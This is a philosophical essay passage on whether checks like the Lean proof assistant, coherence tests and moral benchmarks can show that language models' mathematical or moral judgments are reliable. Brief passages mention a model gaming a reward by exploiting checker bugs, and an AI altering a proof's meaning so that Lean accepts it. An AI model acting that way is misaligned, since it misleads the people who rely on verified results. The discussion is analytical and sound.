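The worry about perception also matters less when we are checking a model. We need a check whose errors don't come from the model's training or from whatever corrupted its training text. A thermometer meets this requirement fairly well, but a person's moral judgment meets it less well, because the same evolutionary history, and often the same culture, shaped both that person and the people who wrote the text.

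### What a proof checker establishes

We can check small sums by counting boxes, but most mathematics is not about anything we can count. We check it by proof instead, and a computer can now check the proofs. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it will reject an invalid proof even if a model has learned from its corpus to make the proof look plausible.

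A recent example is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector and preserves addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator maps some line through zero into itself. Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (one that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space, into itself.

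Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap came to light a few days later. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, proving that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. The company also posted a version of the proof in Lean, which two outside checkers accepted.

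*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a separate rebuild of the Lean version, which passed three checkers. The theorem contradicts two 2023 preprints that argued the answer to the problem was yes. A model that only repeated the literature could easily have answered yes too, but it would not have had a proof that Lean accepts.

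Machine checking can even replace human understanding as a reason to accept a proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes 17.4 million lines of Lean code that prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody yet understands why the argument works, but Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, is more confident in it than in any other proof he has encountered. It is hard to imagine anyone reasonably accepting a moral conclusion from an argument that long that nobody understood.

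The check is only useful if the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an apparent statement of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\quad \text{if } n \ge 3, \text{ then } a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as properly formed but would reject any attempted proof. The more common danger is a correct proof of something other than the advertised theorem. Xena reports that OpenAI released 290 mathematical papers with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

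Checking the formal statement can reduce this risk. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose definitions human experts have checked. No program compared the paper on invariant subspaces with its Lean version, but *Go Check Yourself* unpacked the formal definitions and found that they express the Hilbert space problem.

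Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, Lean's acceptance of the translation does not establish that the original was correct, because the AI may have changed the argument's meaning to get it accepted. In that case, the theorem is still proved if its statement was translated correctly, but by a different argument from the written one.

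Checkers can also have bugs, and these illustrate why independence depends on whether the checkers' failures share a cause, not on whether different people wrote them. The release notes for Lean describe an error that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Nanoda, a checker written by other programmers, accepted the same bogus proof. In another case, which Lean (2026) documents, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but someone could write a proof that exploited both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Both checkers would then fail because one person had set out to fool them. Developers have fixed these bugs, and nobody has found a sign of anything similar in the proof about invariant subspaces.

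### Who checks the axioms?

The proof about invariant subspaces relies on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats claims that imply each other as equal, and another makes related things equal when we group them together. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets us pick a member of any non-empty collection without giving a rule. As a control, Go Check Yourself ran one of the checkers with choice removed from the list of permitted axioms, and the checker rejected the proof.

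The checkers establish that the theorem follows from the axioms, but they provide no evidence that the axioms are true. On that question they are not independent of the model, because the model learned the axioms from mathematicians' writing and Lean's developers took them from the same tradition. If the axiom of choice were false, the model and the checkers would both still accept proofs that rely on it.

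Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, uses this point against the philosopher James Rachels, who had contrasted the two subjects by saying that mathematics has proofs. In the mathematician's sense, morality can have them too. Let $Fx$ mean that $x$ is an act of hurting an animal for fun, $Wx$ that $x$ is wrong, and $a$ the burning of the cat. Then

$$\forall x\,(Fx \to Wx),\;\; Fa \;\vdash\; Wa,$$

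where $\vdash$ means that we can prove what comes after it from what comes before. Lean would accept this proof. It would also accept a proof that burning the cat was not wrong, if we replaced the first premise with the axiom that hurting animals for fun is never wrong.

Rachels could reply that mathematical axioms are self-evident and moral ones are not. Clarke-Doane answers that the axioms are often less evident than the theorems. For example, set theory's axiom of replacement implies, roughly, that if a definable rule assigns something to each member of a set, the things assigned also form a set. Few people find this obvious. Mathematicians accept it largely because it lets them prove other claims that seem right.

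Moral philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. They start with particular judgments that seem plausible, look for principles that unify them, and revise the judgments or the principles when the two conflict. If we justify mathematical axioms in the same way, their justification is no more independent of human judgment than the justification of moral principles is.

People also disagree about axioms in both subjects. Clarke-Doane cites George Boolos, who found it reasonable to doubt that every set has a set of all its subsets. Hermann Weyl rejected the principle, basic to calculus, that any non-empty collection of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. None of them denied that there are mathematical truths.

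Far more people disagree about ethics than about mathematical axioms, but most people, including most mathematicians, have no considered view about which axioms are true. Clarke-Doane thinks we should look at the proportion of disagreement among those who do, and finds it notoriously high. Moral disagreement also tends to follow people's personal and religious commitments, so we can explain some of it away on those grounds, which we can't do for disputes about axioms.

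The proportion probably overstates disagreement about the axioms of mathematics, because people who are content with the usual ones have little reason to form a considered view of them. But the argument undermines the claim that mathematical axioms are self-evident in a way that moral principles are not. Clarke-Doane grants that nobody who believes in mathematical truths denies that 1 + 1 = 2, and adds that nobody who believes in moral truths denies that burning babies for fun is wrong. Neither claim settles which wider mathematical or moral theory is correct.

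Disputes about axioms and disputes about moral principles still have different consequences. A mathematician who accepts the axiom of choice and one who rejects it can use Lean to agree on whether a given proof needs it. They will also agree on everyday arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the axiom. Two people who disagree about eating meat can agree on what follows from each of their principles and be no closer to agreeing on whether to eat it. Pluralists about axioms hold that both mathematicians may be right, each about a different structure.

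The debunker can say that a checker catches the reasoning errors a model picked up in training, which is significant. But the checker can't show that the model's beliefs about sets are true, so it doesn't refute the parity claim about those beliefs.

### Coherence and agreement as moral checks

Many moral judgments rest partly on claims we can check by measurement. If someone condemns a farming practice because it causes pain, a vet can find out whether it does. But as in the hospital example, measuring suffering cannot show what wrongness consists in, so we need another way to check the moral principles themselves.

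The most obvious candidate is coherence. If two of a model's moral judgments contradict each other, at least one is false, even if we don't know which. Checking for coherence can therefore expose moral error, but it does less to establish moral truth, because a false moral outlook can also be coherent, as the defence of slavery largely was.

Some models have done poorly even on this test. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since replaced by newer models. The models answered each of two moral questionnaires about as consistently as people did. But the abstract values they endorsed in one questionnaire explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases in the other, compared with 17–38% for people.

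We might instead look for agreement between cultures, but the strength of this evidence depends on the causes of error. If Street is right, people everywhere think they should care for their own children because natural selection gave them all similar tendencies, so their agreement is like that of the two pupils with the misprinted table. Better evidence would come from people who agree on something that neither selection nor self-interest encourages them to believe. Slaveholders who decided that slavery was wrong, and freed people at great personal loss, are an example. But such people often read the same scriptures and pamphlets. Even if they reached their conclusions independently, a debunker would ask why we should think that moral reflection is right more often than chance.

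Agreement between models adds little to this. In a 2025 study that MINT Lab also describes, seven models judged more than 10,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. Agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared that person in 87%. Their combined judgments, however, came close to the human consensus. We should expect this if each model had learned that consensus imperfectly from text, so it is no evidence that the consensus is correct.

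### A model that judged its own moral arguments

Moral philosophers mostly rely on argument. They look for premises an opponent will accept, draw out their implications and consider objections. If good arguments tend to lead to true conclusions, training a model to argue well might improve its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*.

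The researchers used a larger model to extract dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic solver then checked whether each dilemma was real, meaning that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of the 156 with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 prompts.

For each prompt, a small model called Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared all 28 pairs, in both orders, and picked the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training adjusted the model's parameters to make arguments like the winners more likely.

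The model judged argument quality reasonably well. Given pairs of arguments, it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time, excluding pairs on which it gave no stable answer. Where people's preference was strongest, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time.

After training, the model wrote more like someone handing down a ruling. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. The researchers compared its judgments before and after on material it had not trained on:

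| What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous case changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable, from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

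The model became more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less. But its verdicts were about as likely as before to favor whoever was telling the story, and it did slightly worse on the last two measures. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can improve this kind of consistency without improving the moral judgment it is supposed to indicate. They suggest that when a model is rewarded for reaching a verdict, it bases the verdict on the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question.

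The researchers also got consistent verdicts without further training, by putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt. Its verdicts on the ambiguous cases then changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

The experiment is narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. They trained one small model, once in each configuration, and never used a separate model as the judge. The same parameters produced both the arguments and the judgments, which is close to the worst case for independence. Whatever made the model likely to write a bad argument could also make it rate that argument highly. A separate judge might do better, although it too would have learned what a good moral argument sounds like from human writing.

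The researchers had no list of moral truths against which to judge whether the model's moral judgment was "better." They didn't need one to measure whether the model sided with both parties to the same conflict, because doing so is inconsistent. The training improved one kind of consistency and left another unchanged. Counting it as a failure when the model accepts a user's framing, however, assumes that the model should have challenged that framing.

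The fable benchmark, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe as their only one with unambiguous normative correctness, scores each answer against a single reference moral for the fable. Someone could identify that moral correctly and still think it terrible advice, so the test seems to measure understanding of fables more than knowledge of right and wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's verdicts can become more stable without becoming less pliable, but it provides no direct evidence about whether they moved towards or away from the moral truth.

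### Scoring models without a moral answer key

Most tests of models' moral competence have a similar problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 of the 69 (75%) compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that, except in extreme cases, such a standard can't serve as the moral truth, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity.

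Nor can we solve this by combining people's judgments, since different ways of combining them give different answers and some give incoherent ones. Suppose three people consider whether eating pigs is wrong, whether eating dogs is wrong if eating pigs is, and whether eating dogs is wrong:

| | Eating pigs is wrong | If so, eating dogs is too | Eating dogs is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
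| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another, so a model that matched the majority on every question would get full marks for an inconsistent set of answers.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can give adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This seems a sensible standard for the kind of adviser they have in mind, one for a society whose members disagree. But it doesn't provide the independent check that a moral realist needs, because people decide which verdicts and reasons count as reasonable, and a society can be wrong about that. A slaveholding society, for example, might well have counted approval of slavery as reasonable.

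Moral disagreement among reasonable people makes it difficult to see how anyone could show that a model's moral judgments are reliable. But a debunker should not conclude from it that there are no moral truths, since people may disagree only because the questions are hard.

### Training on checkable answers

So far, the checks have come after training. Developers can also make them part of it. They give a model a problem, let it attempt an answer $y$, and have a program award a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward,

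$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$.

Using a calculator to set the reward reverses an earlier result. In the corpus where "7 + 5 =" was followed by 12 in 98% of cases and 13 in the rest, a model that copied those frequencies had a lower loss than one that put 99.99% on 12. If the reward is instead 1 for an answer that matches a calculator's and 0 otherwise, the copying model averages 0.98 and the other 0.9999. A model that always answers 12 earns the most reward, however many people write 13.

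This training also changes the debunking argument. The corpus and the next-token objective no longer fully explain why the model answers 12, because the explanation has to include a calculator that would have rejected 13. Similarly, if a model is rewarded for writing proofs that Lean accepts, it is no coincidence that its proofs tend to be valid. This gives the debunker a principled reason to treat mathematical and moral concepts differently, at least for models that have had this training and for the parts of mathematics that a program can check. The same holds for empirical claims when the reward depends on the result of an experiment or on whether a piece of code works when it is run.

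The difference has limits. A model can earn the reward without a valid proof by exploiting a bug in the checker, which is a good reason to use several checkers with different weaknesses. Lean also accepts a proof that follows from the axioms whether or not the axioms are true. The training therefore explains why a model is reliable about what follows from the axioms, but it doesn't solve the Benacerraf–Field problem of explaining how beliefs about mathematical objects could be reliable.

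De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that in ethics there is no rule-based program to assign the reward. Developers have to use human raters or models trained on human judgments, and both are likely to share the corpus's errors. The logic solver in the DeepMind experiment could verify that two duties conflicted, but its encoding could not express that one duty mattered more than the other. The researchers suggest that a weighted encoding could, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

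Developers could automate some moral checks, for instance by withholding the reward whenever a model sided with both parties to a dispute. That would probably remove some errors, but a model that consistently sided with the crueller party would get the same reward as one that consistently sided with the kinder party.

Snoswell and colleagues hope to collect many examples of good moral reasoning, train a verifier to recognise it, and use the verifier to train other models. People would have to decide which examples were good, so if they all shared a moral blind spot, the verifier would probably learn it too. Lean's kernel, by contrast, can reject a proof even if every mathematician believes it.

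## Whether mathematics has many correct versions and morality only one

We can't use a proof checker to find out which axioms are true, but some philosophers think this hardly matters, because almost any coherent set of axioms is true of something. The usual example is geometry. If two straight lines cross a third and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the parallel postulate implies that the two lines meet in Euclidean geometry, but in hyperbolic geometry they need not. Each geometry is true of its own kind of line, and as Clarke-Doane points out in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, even people who believe in abstract mathematical objects don't ask which is the true pure geometry.

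Mathematical pluralism extends this attitude to all or nearly all of the rest of mathematics. If every coherent mathematical theory is true of some structure, a mind that reasons coherently can hardly fail to reach mathematical truths. The philosopher JC Beall compares this to helping someone who keeps missing a target by making the target bigger.

Moral realists don't usually think that many conflicting moral views can all be correct. If we sort acts into ten kinds, such as eating meat and lying to spare someone's feelings, we can label each kind permissible or impermissible in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, none of which need contain a contradiction. A realist who thinks only one is right has to explain how we came to hold that one, or something close to it. This difference between moral realism and pluralism about mathematics would remain even if moral and mathematical beliefs did equally well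 on every test of sensitivity, indispensability and independent checking.

### Arithmetic without 17

Berry gives the most careful version of the argument in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*. It starts from the idea that mathematicians are free to choose what they study. They could study the natural numbers with 17 left out. Sums that used to come to 17 would need new answers, and Berry suggests 13, so that 10 + 7 = 13. The result is ugly, since 10 + 3 is also 13, and few people would want to study it. But anyone who did would discover truths about it with the same metaphysical standing as truths about the ordinary numbers.

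Once mathematicians have chosen a structure, they can't choose the facts about it. For example, either there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 or there are not. So something has to determine which structure they mean. The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic can't do this. If they are consistent, they are also true of "nonstandard" structures that have extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and in which some sentences true of the ordinary numbers are false.

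Berry therefore uses second-order axioms, which generalise over properties as well as numbers. The crucial one is induction:

$$\forall P\,\big[\big(P0 \wedge \forall n\,(Pn \to P(n+1))\big) \to \forall n\,Pn\big].$$

By the induction axiom, if 0 has a property, and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does, then every number has it. 0 is reachable from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, and $n+1$ is reachable whenever $n$ is, so every number is reachable this way and there are no extra elements. Two more axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Any two structures that satisfy these axioms match exactly, 0 with 0 and each successor with its counterpart. Logicians call such axioms categorical. They give every sentence of arithmetic a definite truth value, even if nobody can prove or disprove it.

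Berry argues that moral realists can't treat permissibility in this way because they accept what Berry calls the Disagreement Thesis. Suppose two people or communities seem to disagree about whether an act is permissible, and both use the word to guide action in the usual way, by avoiding what they judge impermissible and making amends when they do it. The thesis is that they must be disagreeing about a single proposition. Berry contrasts this with an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which two people argue about whether "the coin" is heavy but could both be right, because each is talking about the coin in his own pocket.

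A mathematical realist can hold that nearly any coherent alternative to our arithmetic would have been true of something just as real, but a moral realist has to deny this of nearly every coherent alternative to our moral standard. The mathematical claim needs qualifying because two coherent theories can contradict each other, such as the theory that exactly four things exist and the theory that exactly five do. Berry avoids such contradictions by restricting each theory of pure mathematics to its own objects.

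In *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, Jonas (2019) finds a similar asymmetry in mathematicians' disputes over axioms. One concerns the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither refute nor prove it. A pluralist can say that it is true of some universes of sets and false of others. The dispute is then about which universe is more useful or beautiful to study, and a moral realist can't say the same about a dispute over capital punishment. Berry's version is less permissive, since it allows that our full conception of sets may already settle the question.

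### How anyone knows what is coherent

On Berry's argument, we no longer have to explain how mathematicians found the true theories, but we do have to explain how they reliably choose coherent ones and work out what follows from them.

Berry's answer begins with ordinary objects. Anything actual is coherent, so examples can show us what is possible. For instance, you might doubt whether three relations could hold among some things in a certain complicated pattern. You will stop doubting if you learn that friendship, being someone's nephew and having served together in the army hold among members of the Swedish royal family in that pattern.

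We learn what is impossible from regularities. With three sundae toppings there are $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations, including no toppings, so nine people can't all choose differently. Someone who thought nine different choices were coherent would need a law of nature to explain why nobody ever makes the ninth, and similar laws for coins, planets and poems. It is far simpler to conclude that a ninth combination is impossible, whatever the objects are. People can then look for general principles behind many such conclusions and revise them when they conflict, much as scientists do.

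The debunker could already say that the ancestor behind the bush had to be right about how many lions there were, whether or not numbers exist. Berry's account uses this point, tracing mathematical knowledge back to being right about such matters. Experience with objects could likewise teach our ancestors that a moral standard was incoherent, but not which of 1,024 coherent standards was correct.

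Berry's account also faces difficulties, because it needs a notion of coherence stronger than the absence of a derivable contradiction. If the first-order axioms of arithmetic are consistent, nobody can derive a contradiction from them together with the claim that they are inconsistent, yet that claim is false. The stronger notion must apply to second-order theories, and no mechanical set of rules captures everything that follows from those. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, considers a related proposal and concludes that knowledge of second-order consequence is at least as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. Berry offers only a sketch in reply. If we could paint some cats white so that the white cats had a certain feature, we can infer that a collection of cats with that feature is coherent. Berry admits that developing this idea is "not trivial".

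Everyday objects also teach us little about very large infinite collections. Berry compares us to someone who has studied the birds of New Mexico and has to guess about those of Canada. Some guesses would be safe, such as that Canadian birds have hollow bones, but fewer than for the birds of New Mexico. Berry thinks the same is true in set theory, where mathematicians have fewer and less confident beliefs about larger sets. That seems a fair description, and it means the explanation works best for the mathematics we were already most sure of.

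Kantians hope to give moral realists a matching explanation by showing that wrongdoing involves some incoherence in the agent's own reasoning. Berry's counterexample is an artificial intelligence that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, which seems perfectly coherent but, if moral realism is true, morally mistaken. Berry claims that mathematical realists have a promising explanation with no equally promising moral counterpart, but doesn't claim that the example refutes the Kantians or rules out some other explanation of moral knowledge. If mathematical realists do have this advantage, a person can accept mathematical realism and reject moral realism without hypocrisy.

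### What pluralism needs

Clarke-Doane, who used the lions to argue that debunking threatens mathematics too, later defended a different asymmetry. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane 2024), a summary of the 2020 book, still holds that anyone who rejects moral realism on epistemological grounds should reject mathematical realism as well. But it argues that one form of realism could be true without the other, because practical questions, unlike most mathematical ones, require a single answer.

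The mathematical half of this position depends on safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false. Mathematicians could easily have accepted different axioms. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins imagines that his predecessors had adopted the principle that a larger set always has more subsets than a smaller one, in which case mathematicians might now think that denying it violates a basic intuition about sets. If there is only one universe of sets, mathematicians could therefore easily have had false beliefs about it, whereas if pluralism is true, they would have had true beliefs about other sets.

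Clarke-Doane explains in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem* that pluralism alone doesn't establish this result. The result also requires that people who accept different axioms mean something different by "set". Otherwise they would be wrong about our sets, however many other universes existed. They must also avoid inconsistent theories. Clarke-Doane finds it striking that mathematicians have usually discovered inconsistencies quickly, but treats whether they could easily have gone wrong as an unsettled empirical question. Pluralism also doesn't help with demands for a causal or explanatory link to the facts, since many universes of sets affect us no more than one does.

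Clarke-Doane also exempts at least part of arithmetic from pluralism. We can code proofs as numbers, so the claim that a theory is consistent amounts to a claim about numbers. If standard set theory is consistent, so is the theory we get by adding the claim that standard set theory is inconsistent. If both theories were equally true, there would be no fixed fact about which theories are consistent, and so none about which theories pluralism makes true. Clarke-Doane's pluralism therefore applies least to arithmetic, the subject on which the parity claim most often relies.

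### Ought and ought*

To see why Clarke-Doane thinks practical questions are different, suppose that morality is plural too. A surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. By one standard, the surgeon ought to do it. By a rival standard, written "ought*", the surgeon ought* not to. Both claims are true because they are about different properties.

When we learn that certain lines meet in one geometry and not in another, no question of pure geometry remains. But *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* by Clarke-Doane argues that a surgeon who knows that she ought to operate, and that she ought* not to by a rival moral standard, still has to decide whether to operate. Clarke-Doane concludes that facts about what we ought to do don't settle what to do, even if there is only one standard, because if knowing that one ought to operate settled the matter, it should still settle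 it after one learned that one ought* not to. This step seems doubtful, since new information often reopens a decision, even though an added premise can't invalidate a deductive proof.

Ramon Das objects that mathematical pluralism also leaves open the practical question of which notion of set to use. Clarke-Doane answers that the main purpose of morality is to guide what we do, and nobody expects that of mathematics.

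In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Berry doubts that the surgeon's question makes sense as Clarke-Doane describes it. Perhaps nobody who understands "ought" can accept that they ought to operate yet have no intention of doing so, unless they are conflicted or weak-willed. Learning that other people follow a different standard might make the surgeon reconsider whether one ought to operate, but that is different from wondering whether to do what one ought. Berry also asks why making a choice should commit anyone to thinking that it fits the moral facts in some special way, since the surgeon could make a choice and remain a pluralist.

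Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, thinks there is a real problem here, but that the existence of rival properties isn't enough to create it. We can define "ought+" so that one ought+ to do whatever one ought to do, except help someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives nobody a reason not to help on Thursdays. Eklund thinks the problem arises if another community could have a word, "ought*", that plays exactly the same part in decisions as our "ought" but applies to different acts. We would then want to know whose concept to use, but we seem unable to ask, since we ought to use ours and they ought* to use theirs. He thinks the same difficulty can arise with a community that recommends different acts using concepts so unlike ours that none is a clear counterpart of "ought".

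Eklund also distinguishes two ideas that Clarke-Doane conflates in discussing objectivity. The surgeon's deliberation has to end in one answer, because the surgeon must either operate or not, but that doesn't make any answer correct independently of what the surgeon thinks. Non-realists can face the problem too. If someone says that the real question is the non-factual one of "what to do", we can imagine a rival question of what to do*, unless answering the first question is just deciding.

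Clarke-Doane (2026) continues the argument in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Timothy Williamson holds that we often state moral truths that don't depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, and calls this realism "cheap", but denies that it settles what to do. A realist might reply that our "ought" marks a more natural division in the world than its rivals do. Clarke-Doane answers that if naturalness isn't itself a normative matter, it has no bearing on what to do, and if it is, it will have rivals of its own. Even if there were no rival properties, we could still ask whether to consult the one we have. Someone deciding whether to save a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that help is possible, but doesn't seem to need to know that helping would be good.

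A realist could also insist that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do, which is close to Berry's point about understanding the word. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is a factual relation, it will have a rival too, and if it is a commitment, then something other than a fact has settled what to do. On this view, only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they think that judging what one ought to do consists in deciding what to do.

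Berry's asymmetry matters more for debunking than Clarke-Doane's, because Berry gives a reason to doubt that our moral beliefs match the moral facts. Clarke-Doane allows that we may know many moral facts but argues that knowing them doesn't settle what to do. A model might be as reliable about one moral standard as it is about addition, but a surgeon who consulted it would still have to decide whether to follow that standard.

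### Clocks, apples and surgeons

One trained model might add in the ordinary way and answer that 9 + 5 = 14, while another adds as on a 12-hour clock and answers that 9 + 5 = 2. Both would answer that 7 + 5 = 12. Clock arithmetic violates the axiom that 0 does not come after any natural number, because 12 acts as 0 and comes after 11. But clock arithmetic is coherent, and the second model is right about it, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

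This verdict assumes that the second model's "+" means clock addition. If its developers trained it on ordinary accounts and its users read "+" in the ordinary way, it seems better to say that it can't add. Without some such limit, almost any mistake would count as correct under pluralism. GPT-J got about a fifth of its two-number sums wrong. But any table with one answer for each sum defines some operation, as arithmetic without 17 does, so GPT-J would be right about the operation its own answers define. We could call it incoherent only if it also accepted a general law that its answers broke, such as the law that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

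If someone puts nine apples in a crate and adds five more, the crate holds 14 apples, and a shopkeeper who relies on the clock model will order the wrong amount of stock. Ordinary arithmetic and the clock model each describe a structure correctly, but only ordinary arithmetic describes the structure that collections of apples have. Clarke-Doane makes the same distinction in geometry, where the question of whether the parallel postulate is true has no single answer in pure mathematics but does have one when the postulate is a claim about physical space.

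Clarke-Doane discusses a suggestion by the physicist Sean Carroll about a universe that contains a limited number of things. In such a universe, addition that wrapped round at a large enough number, as a clock's does at 12, would agree with ordinary addition about every collection that anyone could put together. Counting apples can therefore show that 12-hour clock arithmetic is the wrong tool for counting them, but not that the ordinary numbers go on for ever.

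Suppose instead that one model classifies the surgeon's operation as permissible and the other as impermissible, and that each applies its standard consistently to other cases. If both use "permissible" to guide action as people do, and moral realism of Berry's kind is true, they disagree about the same proposition and at least one of them is wrong. Their consistency doesn't help us find out which. If developers could have produced either standard by choosing a different corpus, the debunker can fairly ask why we should expect training to have found the right one. A pluralist about sets doesn't face that question when two models accept different axioms.

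This gives the debunker a principled difference, but only against realists who believe in a single correct standard. A relativist can say that each model is right by its own standard, just as each adder is right about its own structure, and so can some philosophers who call themselves realists. Clarke-Doane reads Richard Boyd and Frank Jackson as holding that moral words refer to real properties, and that another community's words could refer to different ones. If a model's word "wrong" refers only to what the writers of its corpus condemned, two models trained on different writers may not disagree.

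The difference also depends on what the mathematical realist believes. A realist who thinks there is one true universe of sets can't appeal to pluralism, and has to explain how mathematicians found its axioms, much as a moral realist has to explain how we found the right moral standard.

Most people who ask a model for a sum want to know about apples, money or the load on a bridge. Pluralism can't reassure them, because under it, the clock model is as correct as the ordinary one. They need evidence that a particular arithmetic fits the things they are adding, and they can get it by counting. Someone who asks whether the surgeon may operate is also asking about a real case, but has no similar way to find out which of the two standards fits it.
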